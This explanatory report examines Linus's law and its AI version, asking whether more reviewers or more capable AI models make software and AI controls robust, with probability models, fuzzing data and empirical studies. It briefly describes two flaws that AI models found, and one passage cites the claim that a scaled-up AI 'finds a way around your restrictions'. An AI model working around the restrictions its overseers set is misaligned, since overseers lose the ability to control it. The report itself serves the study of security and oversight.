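# Linus's law and AI: whether many reviewers or much intelligence make software and control systems robust

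## What Linus's law says, and the version of it made for AI

Linus's law is the maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The programmer Eric Raymond coined it in the late 1990s, in an essay about the operating system Linux, and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still leads its development. The reasoning is that a bug that baffles one programmer will look simple to another, and that a project with enough reviewers will soon reach that person. Since about 2018 a related idea has circulated, that machines can do the reviewing and that a system becomes more robust as people apply more intelligence to checking and defending it. "System" here means both ordinary software and the limits and monitors that people put around AI models.

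A bug is any behaviour of a program that its makers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, and an exploit is the method, usually a piece of code, for attacking through it. A patch is a change to the program that fixes a bug once users install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the defenders do not know about or have not yet fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier estimated in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2018) that a large modern program has hundreds or thousands of bugs. Only some of these are vulnerabilities, attackers could exploit only some of those, and they actually discover and use fewer still.

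Raymond's law came out of open-source software, whose source code (the text programmers write) anyone may read, change and pass on. A company that sells closed-source software keeps its source code private.

### Raymond's argument

Before he came across Linux in 1993, Raymond believed that operating systems and other very large programs had to come from a small group that worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready. He called this the cathedral style. Torvalds took contributions from almost anybody, and in the early days he sometimes released a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day. Raymond compared this to a bazaar. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) argued that the two styles rest on opposite beliefs about bugs. Cathedral builders think bugs are deep problems that a dedicated few must spend months hunting, so they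 release rarely. Bazaar builders release constantly because they expect bugs to become shallow soon after a crowd starts using each new version.

Raymond words the law in two ways in the essay's chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. In the longer version, he writes that with a large enough base of co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". The line about eyeballs is his informal paraphrase. It leaves out both the "almost" and the testers, which has misled many readers.

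Raymond's earlier draft of the law said that every problem "will be transparent to somebody", which implied that the same person would find the problem and see how to fix it. Torvalds replied that the person who understands and fixes a problem is often not the one who first pins it down, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction. Torvalds's ranking is one maintainer's judgement from the 1990s, but it matters because extra finders speed up the whole process if finding is the harder job, and lengthen the queue of unfixed problems if fixing is.

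Raymond gave two explanations for why more people help. The weaker one appeals to the "Delphi effect", the finding that the averaged opinion of many equally expert observers predicts better than the opinion of one observer picked at random. Finding bugs doesn't involve averaging, because one correct report is enough even if everyone else noticed nothing. The stronger explanation is variety. Each new user strains the program in a different way, and each co-developer brings different tools and habits of attention. Adding people doesn't make the worst bug any easier for the developer who is stuck on it, but it raises the chance that somebody else will find it easy, so whether a bug is "shallow" depends on both the bug and the person looking at it.

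In September 2000 Raymond added a section to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that explains this in more detail. A subtle bug often produces several different symptoms, and several trails lead from the symptoms back to the fault. Some trails are short and others are very hard to follow, and a developer can't tell which is which from the symptom. Someone who tries them one at a time is as likely to start with a hard one as a short one. If many people each start on a different trail, one of them will probably be on the shortest, and once the fix ships the rest can stop. Raymond accepted that skill and familiarity with the code matter a lot for simple bugs that anyone can reproduce. For subtle ones he thought a crowd would do better than a few experts "even if the few have a much higher average skill level". Of everything in the essay, this claim fits least well with the AI version of the law,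 which relies on skill. Raymond had no measurements to support the claim, and remarked in a note that data on how the difficulty of the trails varies would be extremely valuable.

Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* gave a well-known reason to doubt that crowds could work on software: adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Among N people there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so ten programmers have 45 channels to maintain and twenty have 190. Doubling the staff at best doubles the work done, while the channels roughly quadruple. Raymond answered that the formula assumes everybody talks to everybody. An open-source project typically has a core of one to three developers and a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors, often in the hundreds, who report to the core and rarely deal with one another. With a core of three and a halo of 300, the project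 has 303 channels if the core developers all talk to each other and each member of the halo reports to one of them. It would have 45,753 if everyone had to confer with everyone else. Raymond therefore rephrased the law as "Debugging is parallelizable," a wording he credited to Jeff Dutky.

This is a good reply to Brooks, but only for tasks that people can do separately. Finding bugs is mostly such a task, but deciding on a program's design is not. Three people must also read everything that 300 send in. Raymond thought this was manageable because testers who can see the source code write reports that take little time to act on.

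### Why Linux's survival proves little

Raymond's evidence for the law was Linux's stability. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed because of bad interactions and undiscovered deep bugs. Instead, Linux machines ran for months or years without a restart.

The inference holds only if nothing except many reviewers could have kept Linux reliable, and Raymond himself describes several other possible causes. He credited Torvalds with "a sixth sense for avoiding bugs" and with a conservative, simplifying approach to design. He granted that Linux was no great conceptual leap. It followed the pattern of Unix, an older operating system whose problems people had had two decades to learn about. Cautious users could stay on a version marked stable and let others run the risky one. In a late note to *The Cathedral and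 the Bazaar*, he suspected that openness might be only one of "three co-equal drivers" of quality, alongside developers choosing their own projects and refusing to ship before the work is done.

Bezroukov (1999) also argued in *A second look at the Cathedral and the Bazaar* that the bazaar metaphor contradicts itself. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) suggests that much open-source code was decent because its authors worried that somebody would look at it and judge them, so the code could be good even if hardly anybody did.

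Uptime has another limitation as evidence, which matters most for security. A machine that runs for two years shows that ordinary use does not set off a disastrous bug. But many vulnerabilities don't show up in ordinary use, because only an attacker would think to send the unusual input that triggers them, so Linux could have had many of these and never crashed.

Raymond gives better evidence in his notes. In August 1997 a group of programmers launched EGCS as a deliberate trial of his ideas. It was a rival version of GCC, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run). The two projects ran side by side for about twenty months. They had started from the same code and drew on the same population of volunteers, but EGCS worked in the open, while GCC kept a closed group and rarely released new versions. EGCS pulled ahead on features within months, and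 many users found its unfinished snapshots more reliable than GCC's latest stable release. In April 1999 GCC's sponsor, the Free Software Foundation, handed the official project to the EGCS team. Raymond called this about as close to a controlled experiment as one could ask for. However, it is one case, and the projects differed in openness, pace of releases and leadership all at once. On reliability, Raymond reports users' impressions and gives no bug counts for either project. The case supports the bazaar approach as a whole, but does not show how much the number of reviewers contributed.

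### Testers as well as readers, and closed code as well as open

Raymond's formal statement of the law is about testers who run into problems and developers who fix them. Jeff Jones (2006), writing for Microsoft, went back to the essay and found that this statement does not mention visual inspection of code and is not restricted to open source. People who quote the slogan, however, usually picture volunteers reading source code, and usually want to show that open-source software is safer.

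Jones was responding to a white paper, distributed by the Linux company Red Hat, which argued that software is more secure "when you can inspect the code". He objected that being able to inspect code does not mean anybody does. He compared an open project that has five core developers and about twenty users who also contribute code with a closed project that has fifty developers and fifty testers. Each also has 500 active users who report problems. Nobody, he argued, would expect the open project to find and fix more bugs merely because it is open. The result depends on how many people look for bugs and how many fix them. By that measure Microsoft had plenty of people looking, and Jones mentioned the more than one million people who tried a major update of Windows XP before its release.

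Jones had an interest in defending his employer, but he read the text correctly. Access to the source code still makes a difference to bug reports. Raymond observed that users who cannot see the source tend to report surface symptoms, leave out background the developer needs, and seldom explain how to reproduce the fault, whereas a tester who can read the code may point to the faulty line. Jones's substitute was software that automatically sends the technical details of a crash to Microsoft. This helps with bugs that cause crashes, but much less with vulnerabilities that ordinary users never trigger, which a person or a machine has to search for deliberately.

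### The claim about intelligence

In this report, a reviewer is any person, program or AI model that examines a system for flaws. The numbers claim is Linus's law itself, that adding reviewers makes flaws easy to find and fix. Its AI analogue, the intelligence claim, is that a system's robustness grows with the intelligence applied to checking and defending it.

No one person formulated the intelligence claim, as Raymond did Linus's law. Several people arrived at it in different words, some without thinking of Linus's law. Schneier's 2018 essay is one of the earlier full statements. He argued from economics that software is full of bugs because the market will not pay for the slow work of removing them, and that machine learning could make that work cheap. He imagined programmers a decade later reminiscing about the years when vulnerabilities were still "a thing", before every compiler had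 a built-in tool that found and fixed them before release. He said he would bet on this outcome, but he expected a dangerous period first, when attackers would use the same tools to find flaws in software already in use.

Microsoft was an early example of the idea in practice. It had collected 13 million bugs and work items since 2001 and needed to sort the security problems from the rest. Its engineers wrote that they "couldn't just apply more people to the problem", so they trained a model. Schneier (2020), in *Vulnerability Finding Using Machine Learning*, relayed their report that it distinguished security bugs from other bugs correctly 99 percent of the time. By November 2024 the imagined programmer was someone who remembers the time "before the AIs found them all", though Schneier (2024), in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, added that the world was "not even remotely there yet".

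In 2026, as AI models were finding many vulnerabilities, writers made the link to Raymond explicit. In *tired*, a short post on a security forum, the user aristot73 updated the law to "given enough tokens, all bugs are shallow". (A token is the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so the number of tokens roughly measures how much work the model does.) Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, developed the idea more carefully. He argued that human attackers and defenders have each searched only a small part of the software that could contain flaws, so they rarely find the same ones, and attackers keep most of what they find. Capable AI would make the search far more thorough. In the limit, defenders would find every flaw and attackers would have no zero-days left. Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the cost of intelligence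 falls towards zero. Shlegeris, in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, expects the gain to come from security rules that are too laborious for human staff to carry out.

These versions differ in what has to increase. "Enough tokens" means more work, and a thousand runs of one model would satisfy it, so it is close to the claim about numbers, with copies in place of people. Schneier was counting on finders getting better, and a better reviewer may see a kind of flaw that no amount of weaker reviewing would find. Chauvin asks whether the search will become dense or whether each generation of models will keep finding more elaborate vulnerabilities. He guesses that the strongest model of early 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, had found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He calls the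 number difficult to estimate and invites others to dispute it.

Both claims have also been applied to AI systems themselves. The reviewers then examine controls, which are measures that limit or check what a system can do, such as permissions, filters and monitors. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies the numbers claim, arguing that if many outsiders have the means and the incentive to examine an AI system, its flaws should come to light sooner, as they do in security research. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects a bolder counterpart of the intelligence claim, which holds that safety will "take care of itself" because it is a capability of a model, and capabilities improve as developers build larger models.

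### Where the claims can break

No later step can happen until a reviewer finds the flaw. For this step, the numbers claim implies hiring more reviewers, while the intelligence claim implies getting better ones. Raymond thought more reviewers would help more than better ones even with subtle bugs, where one might expect brilliance to matter.

His argument depended on the reviewers differing from one another. Two reviewers who each miss half the flaws will together miss a quarter of them if their misses are independent, but half if they miss the same ones. Raymond reported that duplicated effort was almost never a problem for Linux, and attributed this partly to the variety of people involved. But in 2026 Torvalds said that duplicate reports had overrun the Linux security mailing list, according to *Open Source Makes Bugs Shallow Linus Torvalds Says AI Makes Them Public*. Many contributors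 were finding the same bug, often with the same AI tool, and he now advises people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public. Finding the same bugs does not prove that the tools also miss the same bugs, but it suggests that a thousand users of one model are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent reviewers.

A known flaw can still do harm until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Fixing flaws may now be a bigger challenge than finding them, the reverse of Torvalds's ranking. Open Source Security proposes rewording the law for large language models (LLMs) as "With enough LLMs, you're going to be disclosing this stuff forever". It describes what a volunteer must do for each genuine report: write an advisory, register the vulnerability, agree on a plan with the person who reported it, perhaps warn other projects, and publish everything together with the new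 version.

Attackers can buy the same intelligence. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, thinks flaw-finding tools are more useful to defenders, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. But attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and Chauvin expects people who are slow to install patches to fare badly in 2026 and 2027. More intelligence on both sides could therefore make the code sounder but leave many of its users worse off for a while.

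An AI model may respond to the restrictions placed on it, which is a difficulty Raymond never had to consider with bugs. A bug stays where the programmer left it, so a reviewer who misses it once can still find it later. *Robustness to Scale*, an essay on which safety methods keep working as AI systems grow more capable, contains the line "When you scale the AI up, it finds a way around your restrictions". If that is right, the same advance that improves the overseer (a person or another model that judges what the AI does) also improves the AI, and robustness depends on which of the two gains more.

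## How the chance of finding a flaw depends on the number and the skill of reviewers

The detection probability, p, is the chance that one reviewer finds a given flaw in one examination. If n reviewers examine a program and none of them influences another, they all miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n. The number of reviewers needed then depends heavily on p:

| Detection probability p | Reviewers for a 50% chance of finding the flaw | Reviewers for a 95% chance |
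|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If each reviewer independently has a small chance p of noticing a flaw, about 3/p reviewers are needed for a 95 percent chance that at least one notices it. A project with 300 testers has a 95 percent chance of catching a flaw that one tester in a hundred would notice. If only one in a thousand would notice it, the chance drops to 26 percent.

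In this model, Linus's law holds for every flaw with p above zero, because the chance that all n reviewers miss it, (1 − p)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. But "enough eyeballs" can mean thousands of reviewers, and if none of the available reviewers is able to see a flaw, no number of them will find it.

### More reviewers or better ones

Adding reviewers raises n, and adding intelligence raises p. When p is small but above zero, the chance that a flaw survives review is close to e^(−pn), so it depends only on the product pn. A reviewer twice as likely to find the flaw is then worth two ordinary ones, and the choice between them depends on price.

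AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues for cheap AI models roughly on the grounds that a thousand adequate detectives who search everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. AISLE is a security company that works on this kind of search, so it has an interest in the answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE's experiments did not show that a cheap model, left to search a large body of code on its own, finds the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

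*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) compares security to the "proof of work" in cryptocurrencies, where success depends on raw computation: "You don't get points for being clever." Its evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models tried to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, at $12,500 each, and the models were still improving with more tokens when the budget ran out. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, nine independent attempts give about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. No other model succeeded, but ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't succeed, because one with a 25 percent chance per attempt would still fail all ten about 6 percent of the time.

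The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks proof of work is the wrong analogy for finding flaws with a language model. In proof of work, any machine that keeps trying will eventually succeed. Repeated runs of a language model follow different lines of reasoning, but the code and the model both limit how many are possible. Once the runs have exhausted these, he argues, the limit is the model's intelligence.

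His example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start, which is usually harmless. Elsewhere, the code would crash if one report both deleted the last entry in a list and added a new one. That looked impossible, because the start of the stretch would have to be below one number and above a larger one. But the code compares numbers incorrectly when they are about two billion apart, and the missing check lets an attacker send a start that far from the others. Anyone who can connect to the machine can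 therefore crash it.

A reviewer has to put all of this together. According to antirez, weak models often flag the missing check or the faulty comparison because each looks like a familiar kind of bug, but without identifying how they combine. Somewhat stronger models, he says, guess less and so are less likely to report anything. If he is right, p for this flaw stays near zero over a wide range of ability and then rises sharply. But his evidence is his own trials, and it is hard to distinguish zero from a very small p that way. If p is 0.001, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred runs will all miss the flaw.

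Mythos Preview also needed many runs to find this flaw, though its greater intelligence seems to have made finding it possible. Anthropic ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and the run that found the flaw cost under $50. The runs concentrated on different files, so they were not repeats of one experiment, but roughly 0.001 per run is a reasonable guess at p.

### When flaws differ in difficulty

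A real program has many flaws, each with its own detection probability p. The expected number that survive n reviewers is the sum of (1 − p)^n over all of them, which can't be calculated from the average p alone. For example, if a program has 100 flaws, half with p = 0.1 and half with p = 0.001, about 51 are left after 29 reviewers: two of the easy ones and nearly all the hard ones. If all 100 had the average p of about 0.05, only 22 would be left. Reviewers find most of the easy flaws early, so the rate at which they first find flaws is a poor predictor of how quickly they will find the rest.

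AI agents show the same pattern. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the two runs together should have reproduced about 79, but they reproduced 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one, and further attempts added none. The agent reproduced 45 flaws in both runs and 18 in only one, while the 36 it never reproduced may have been beyond its ability. Reproducing a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one, but it lets the researchers see what the agent missed.

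Mathematics problems provide cleaner data, because researchers can run a model thousands of times and check every answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by a family of models on 128 problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law k^(−b), because a small number of very hard problems came to dominate it. They proved that the power law arises when enough problems have a success probability p close to zero, specifically when the density of problems behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0.

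### Why reliability grows so slowly

Software engineers had seen this effect decades earlier. In the mid-1980s Edward Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the chance of failure in the next test fell roughly as k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant. Ten times as much testing therefore makes a system about ten times more reliable. If the chance of failure fell exponentially, the same testing would improve reliability far more. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) tried to explain the slower decline in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*.

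Suppose testers run random tests and fix each bug as soon as a test exposes it. If bug i makes a fraction E_i of tests fail, it is still there after t tests with probability e^(−E_i t). This is the survival formula again, with tests in place of reviewers. While the bug is there it adds E_i to the failure rate, so the expected failure rate of the whole system is

E(t) = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t)

By this time, almost all bugs with E_i far above 1/t are gone. Bugs with E_i far below 1/t probably remain but rarely cause failures. Most failures therefore come from bugs with E_i near 1/t, which testers are about to find.

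Now suppose that there are as many bugs that spoil between one test in a thousand and one in ten thousand as there are between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and so on down. Tenfold more testing clears one of these bands and brings testers to the next. The next band has just as many bugs, but each causes a tenth as many failures, so the failure rate falls to a tenth. In symbols, the density of bugs with failure rate ε is k/ε, and

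E(t) = ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t

Brady and colleagues derived this result in a different way. Let N be the number of bugs left and E the failure rate. If testing removes each bug it finds, then dN/dt = −E, and N + Et changes at the rate t · dE/dt. This rate is never positive, because the failure rate only falls. Since N + Et starts at N₀, the original number of bugs, Et can never exceed N₀, and the failure rate can never exceed N₀/t. They then argued that the failure rate of a large system stays close to a limit of this form, k/t, over the wide range in which the number of tests is much larger than the original number of bugs but much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

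The upper limit on the failure rate follows from the assumptions, but real systems stay close to it only if they contain many hard-to-find bugs. If difficulty were spread evenly on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one, the failure rate would fall as 1/t², and in a system with only a few bugs it falls exponentially. The main evidence that real systems contain enough hard-to-find bugs is Adams's data, in which the density of the rarer bugs was close to k/ε across many commercial products.

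In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson applied the result to security, arguing that it covers any type of bug numerous enough for statistics to apply. Testers take about ten minutes to find a bug that appears every ten minutes, and perhaps half an hour longer to find one that appears every 42 minutes. After a million hours of testing, they should have found nearly every bug that appears more often than once in a million hours. A system that must run for 100,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

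Suppose a better reviewer is ten times as likely to find each flaw that is still hard to find. By the formula, this has exactly the same effect as ten times the testing, which clears one more band of bugs and leaves the others. Intelligence that makes all flaws easier to find by the same factor therefore has the same diminishing returns as adding reviewers. It avoids them only if it helps most with the hardest flaws, as it seems to have done in OpenBSD.

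### The exponential cost of fuzzing

Fuzzing is automatic testing in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. It comes close to raising n alone, since adding machines adds attempts of the same quality. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what those attempts achieve by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. One set contained 25 programs with at least one known vulnerability each, and they fuzzed each of these programs 20 times for up to six hours.

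Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose by about the same amount. For eight-minute campaigns, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97 percent of the variation. If one doubling finds one more vulnerability, then finding five more takes 32 times as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. Finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time takes only twice as many machines.

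Böhme and Falk recorded when each discovery happened and divided the times by two, four, eight and so on, instead of running thousands of machines. This assumes that machines share everything they learn without overhead, and the result about speed follows from that assumption. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed for new discoveries is a real finding about how discoveries slow down over time. Real machines do not cooperate perfectly, so even more of them would be needed.

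The survival formula explains the straight line. As the number of machines doubles repeatedly, the chance of discovering any one vulnerability stays near zero at first, then climbs over a few doublings and levels off near one. If vulnerabilities are spread evenly from easy to hard on a scale of doublings, which is the same k/ε spread as before, each further doubling lets the machines find about the same number of additional ones. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 flaws spread this way and got a line much like the measured one. The law fails if there is only one flaw or if all the flaws are equally hard to find.

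This relationship is also only approximate for measures other than vulnerabilities. On three of six larger programs, repeatedly doubling the number of machines did not produce steady growth in the number of useful new inputs. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight. In the library libxml2, the amount of code reached jumped unexpectedly, and continuing the experiment for three months revealed two straight phases with different slopes.

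Böhme and Falk concluded that people should build smarter fuzzers instead of renting more machines. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher they quote, remarked that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, because a fuzzer that knows the grammar of the expected input can cut the cost of finding it by orders of magnitude. A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows that p can be tiny for one kind of reviewer and quite ordinary for another. An attacker triggers it with a single video frame that has 65,536 sections, where real video has a handful. Random changes to a video file will almost never produce such a frame, but a reader who compares the size of two counters in the code can see the problem. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Mythos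 Preview found the flaw, which is not very dangerous, in a search of several hundred runs that cost about $10,000.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently, so the table's figures are too optimistic when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Testers also concentrate on what interests them. Brady and colleagues noted that when one tester hands over a program that has come to seem reliable, the next often finds several important bugs quickly. They recommended that testers work in parallel instead of one after another. Their observation supports Raymond's emphasis on variety, since the second tester need not be cleverer than the first.

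The formula also leaves out false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) describes a test in which AI models scanned the same code five times and researchers compared the results with those of a commercial scanner. The models found 158 of the flaws on the scanner's list, 134 of them in all five runs. They also made 161 other reports, of which only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared just once. Some of these other reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but repeating a scan added few known flaws and mostly produced more unconfirmed reports for somebody to check.

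In the model, the program also stays the same, but real programs keep changing. Zhu and colleagues found in 2021 that recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs found by fuzzing, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025). Anderson suggested in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that a product may reach a rough balance in which each release adds about as much unreliability as bug-fixing has removed since the last one. More reviewing would then shift the balance but never remove all the flaws.

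Finally, the derivation of k/t assumes that testers fix every bug as soon as they find it. But according to Adams, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them.

### When reviewers stop finding flaws

A falling rate of discovery means that the next test is less likely to reveal something new, but not necessarily that few flaws remain. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for species, where a species might be a branch of the program that an input reaches or a kind of crash that it causes. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught, a method that Alan Turing developed during his wartime codebreaking. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and three behaviours have appeared only once, the next input has about a three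 in a million chance of revealing a new behaviour.

This is a probability per attempt, and it does not determine how many flaws are left. One program might have ten flaws, each of which a random input triggers once in ten million tries, and another might have a million flaws, each triggered once in a trillion. The chance that the next input triggers a flaw is about one in a million for both. A search a thousand times as powerful would soon find all the flaws in the first program but would go on finding flaws in the second for a very long time. Even when a campaign has found no error, the method gives only an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018).

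The estimate also applies only to the search that produced it. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that it cannot reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reachable Coverage*, so it can stop finding bugs while many remain in that code. Many fuzzers also build on inputs that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error can therefore rise during a campaign. An estimate that assumes a fixed chance does not account for this. In records of 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects, Shirai and colleagues found that fuzzing caught many bugs early because they existed before it began, but the sessions kept reaching new code long afterwards.

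Repeated AI reviews also yield fewer new findings each time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical AI scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 appeared in all ten. A second scan added 32 new findings on average, a third added 18, and later scans added ever fewer. The ten scans together produced 243 distinct findings, and the paper estimates that the same model and search rules could produce at most 302. According to the paper, this figure is not an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow, because repeating the scan cannot supply knowledge that the model and rules lack.

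## What studies and failures show about many human reviewers

Researchers who have tested Linus's law on large projects have mostly found that the files or projects more people worked on have more known flaws, not fewer. These researchers have had to work from historical records. An ideal test would give copies of one program to crowds of different sizes and compare the flaws each crowd missed.

### Files with many developers

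Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed, according to the summary in Millar's *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022).

In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely described the design in full and repeated the study on two other open-source projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. For the kernel, he took every file changed in the 16 months before the release and counted how many people had changed each one. He then traced the vulnerabilities reported over the next five years to the files that needed a patch.

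| Project | Developers | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Average developers per vulnerable file | Average developers per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 776 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 2,541 | 67 | 6 | 3 |

In this version of the data, 44.4 percent of the kernel files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, about fifteen times the 2.9 percent rate among the rest. That ratio is based on roughly 60 files. More than nine-tenths of the vulnerable files had eight developers or fewer, so having many developers on a file can't be the main source of the kernel's vulnerabilities. Nine is only an example of a cut-off. Among files with four or more developers, 11.2 percent were vulnerable, about four times the kernel average.

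Meneely also built a network that linked two developers if they had changed the same file in the same month. Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable. He took this as support for Raymond, because it suggests that the groups should have worked together more. It fits Brooks's view just as well, since trouble coordinating may have led the groups to make mistakes.

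A person who changes a file is not necessarily reviewing it, and every change can add a flaw, so counting reviewers is a more direct way to test whether many reviewers make software robust. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) did this in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*. They compared 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, with 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. In a code review, other developers examine a proposed change before it goes into the program. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

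*Linus's Law: More Eyes Fewer Flaws in Open Source Projects* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) found no support for the law either, despite its title. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers had more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the researchers found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks, which are copies of a project that people make to work on it. They used forks as a stand-in for developers, a rough measure because many people who copy a project never contribute to it.

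### Why people and flaws go together

A complicated file that handles network connections will need a lot of work, which brings in more developers and more mistakes. In Meneely's kernel data, vulnerable files had gone through 14.2 recorded changes on average and the others 4.0, a wider gap than the one in the number of developers. If every change carried the same small risk of adding a vulnerability, files with many developers would have more vulnerabilities even if the number of developers had no effect of its own. Large groups of developers also include newcomers, and in a later analysis of the Apache web server, Meneely and other colleagues found that a change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code.

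The Chromium result has a similar problem. A development team may call in extra reviewers because a change looks dangerous, just as patients in intensive care see more doctors because they are already more likely to die. Accounting for file size removes some of this effect, but a short file can be dangerous too.

These studies also count only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. Meneely called the remaining files "neutral" because he couldn't know that they were safe. A file that nobody examines will have no recorded vulnerabilities, and if more reviewers find more flaws, their files will look worse. *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) measures a project's quality by the share of its changes that fix bugs. It suggests that the most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub have a high share because they attract communities large enough to find bugs efficiently,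 as Linus's law predicts. If so, a large number of fixes is partly a sign of good reviewing.

Favato and colleagues avoided this problem by counting flaws with automatic tools, which search a neglected file as thoroughly as a popular one. But such tools look for suspicious patterns in code, and many of these are harmless. Flaws in general are also a poor guide to vulnerabilities. In Chromium, Meneely and others found that the files with the most bugs for their size were not those with the most vulnerabilities for their size.

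The correlations are therefore weak evidence that extra people make code worse. They are better evidence against the strong form of the numbers claim, that having many reviewers makes busy files safer than quiet ones. The weaker form, that reviewers remove some of the flaws that busy files accumulate, could still be true. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that support it, including Thompson and Wagner's study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

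### Paying a crowd to search

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws in a company's software. It tests whether more reviewers find more bugs more cleanly than a count of developers does, because the outsiders only search for flaws and cannot add any. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) analysed 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of participating researchers. A programme with twice as many researchers therefore found about 2.1 times as many bugs, with no sign of diminishing returns.

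This is the measurement most favourable to the claim that more reviewers find more bugs, but it probably overstates the effect. It compares different companies, and a company with a lot of software will attract more researchers and also have more bugs for them to find. The data also come from records of rewards, which seem to leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs will rise with the number of people almost automatically.

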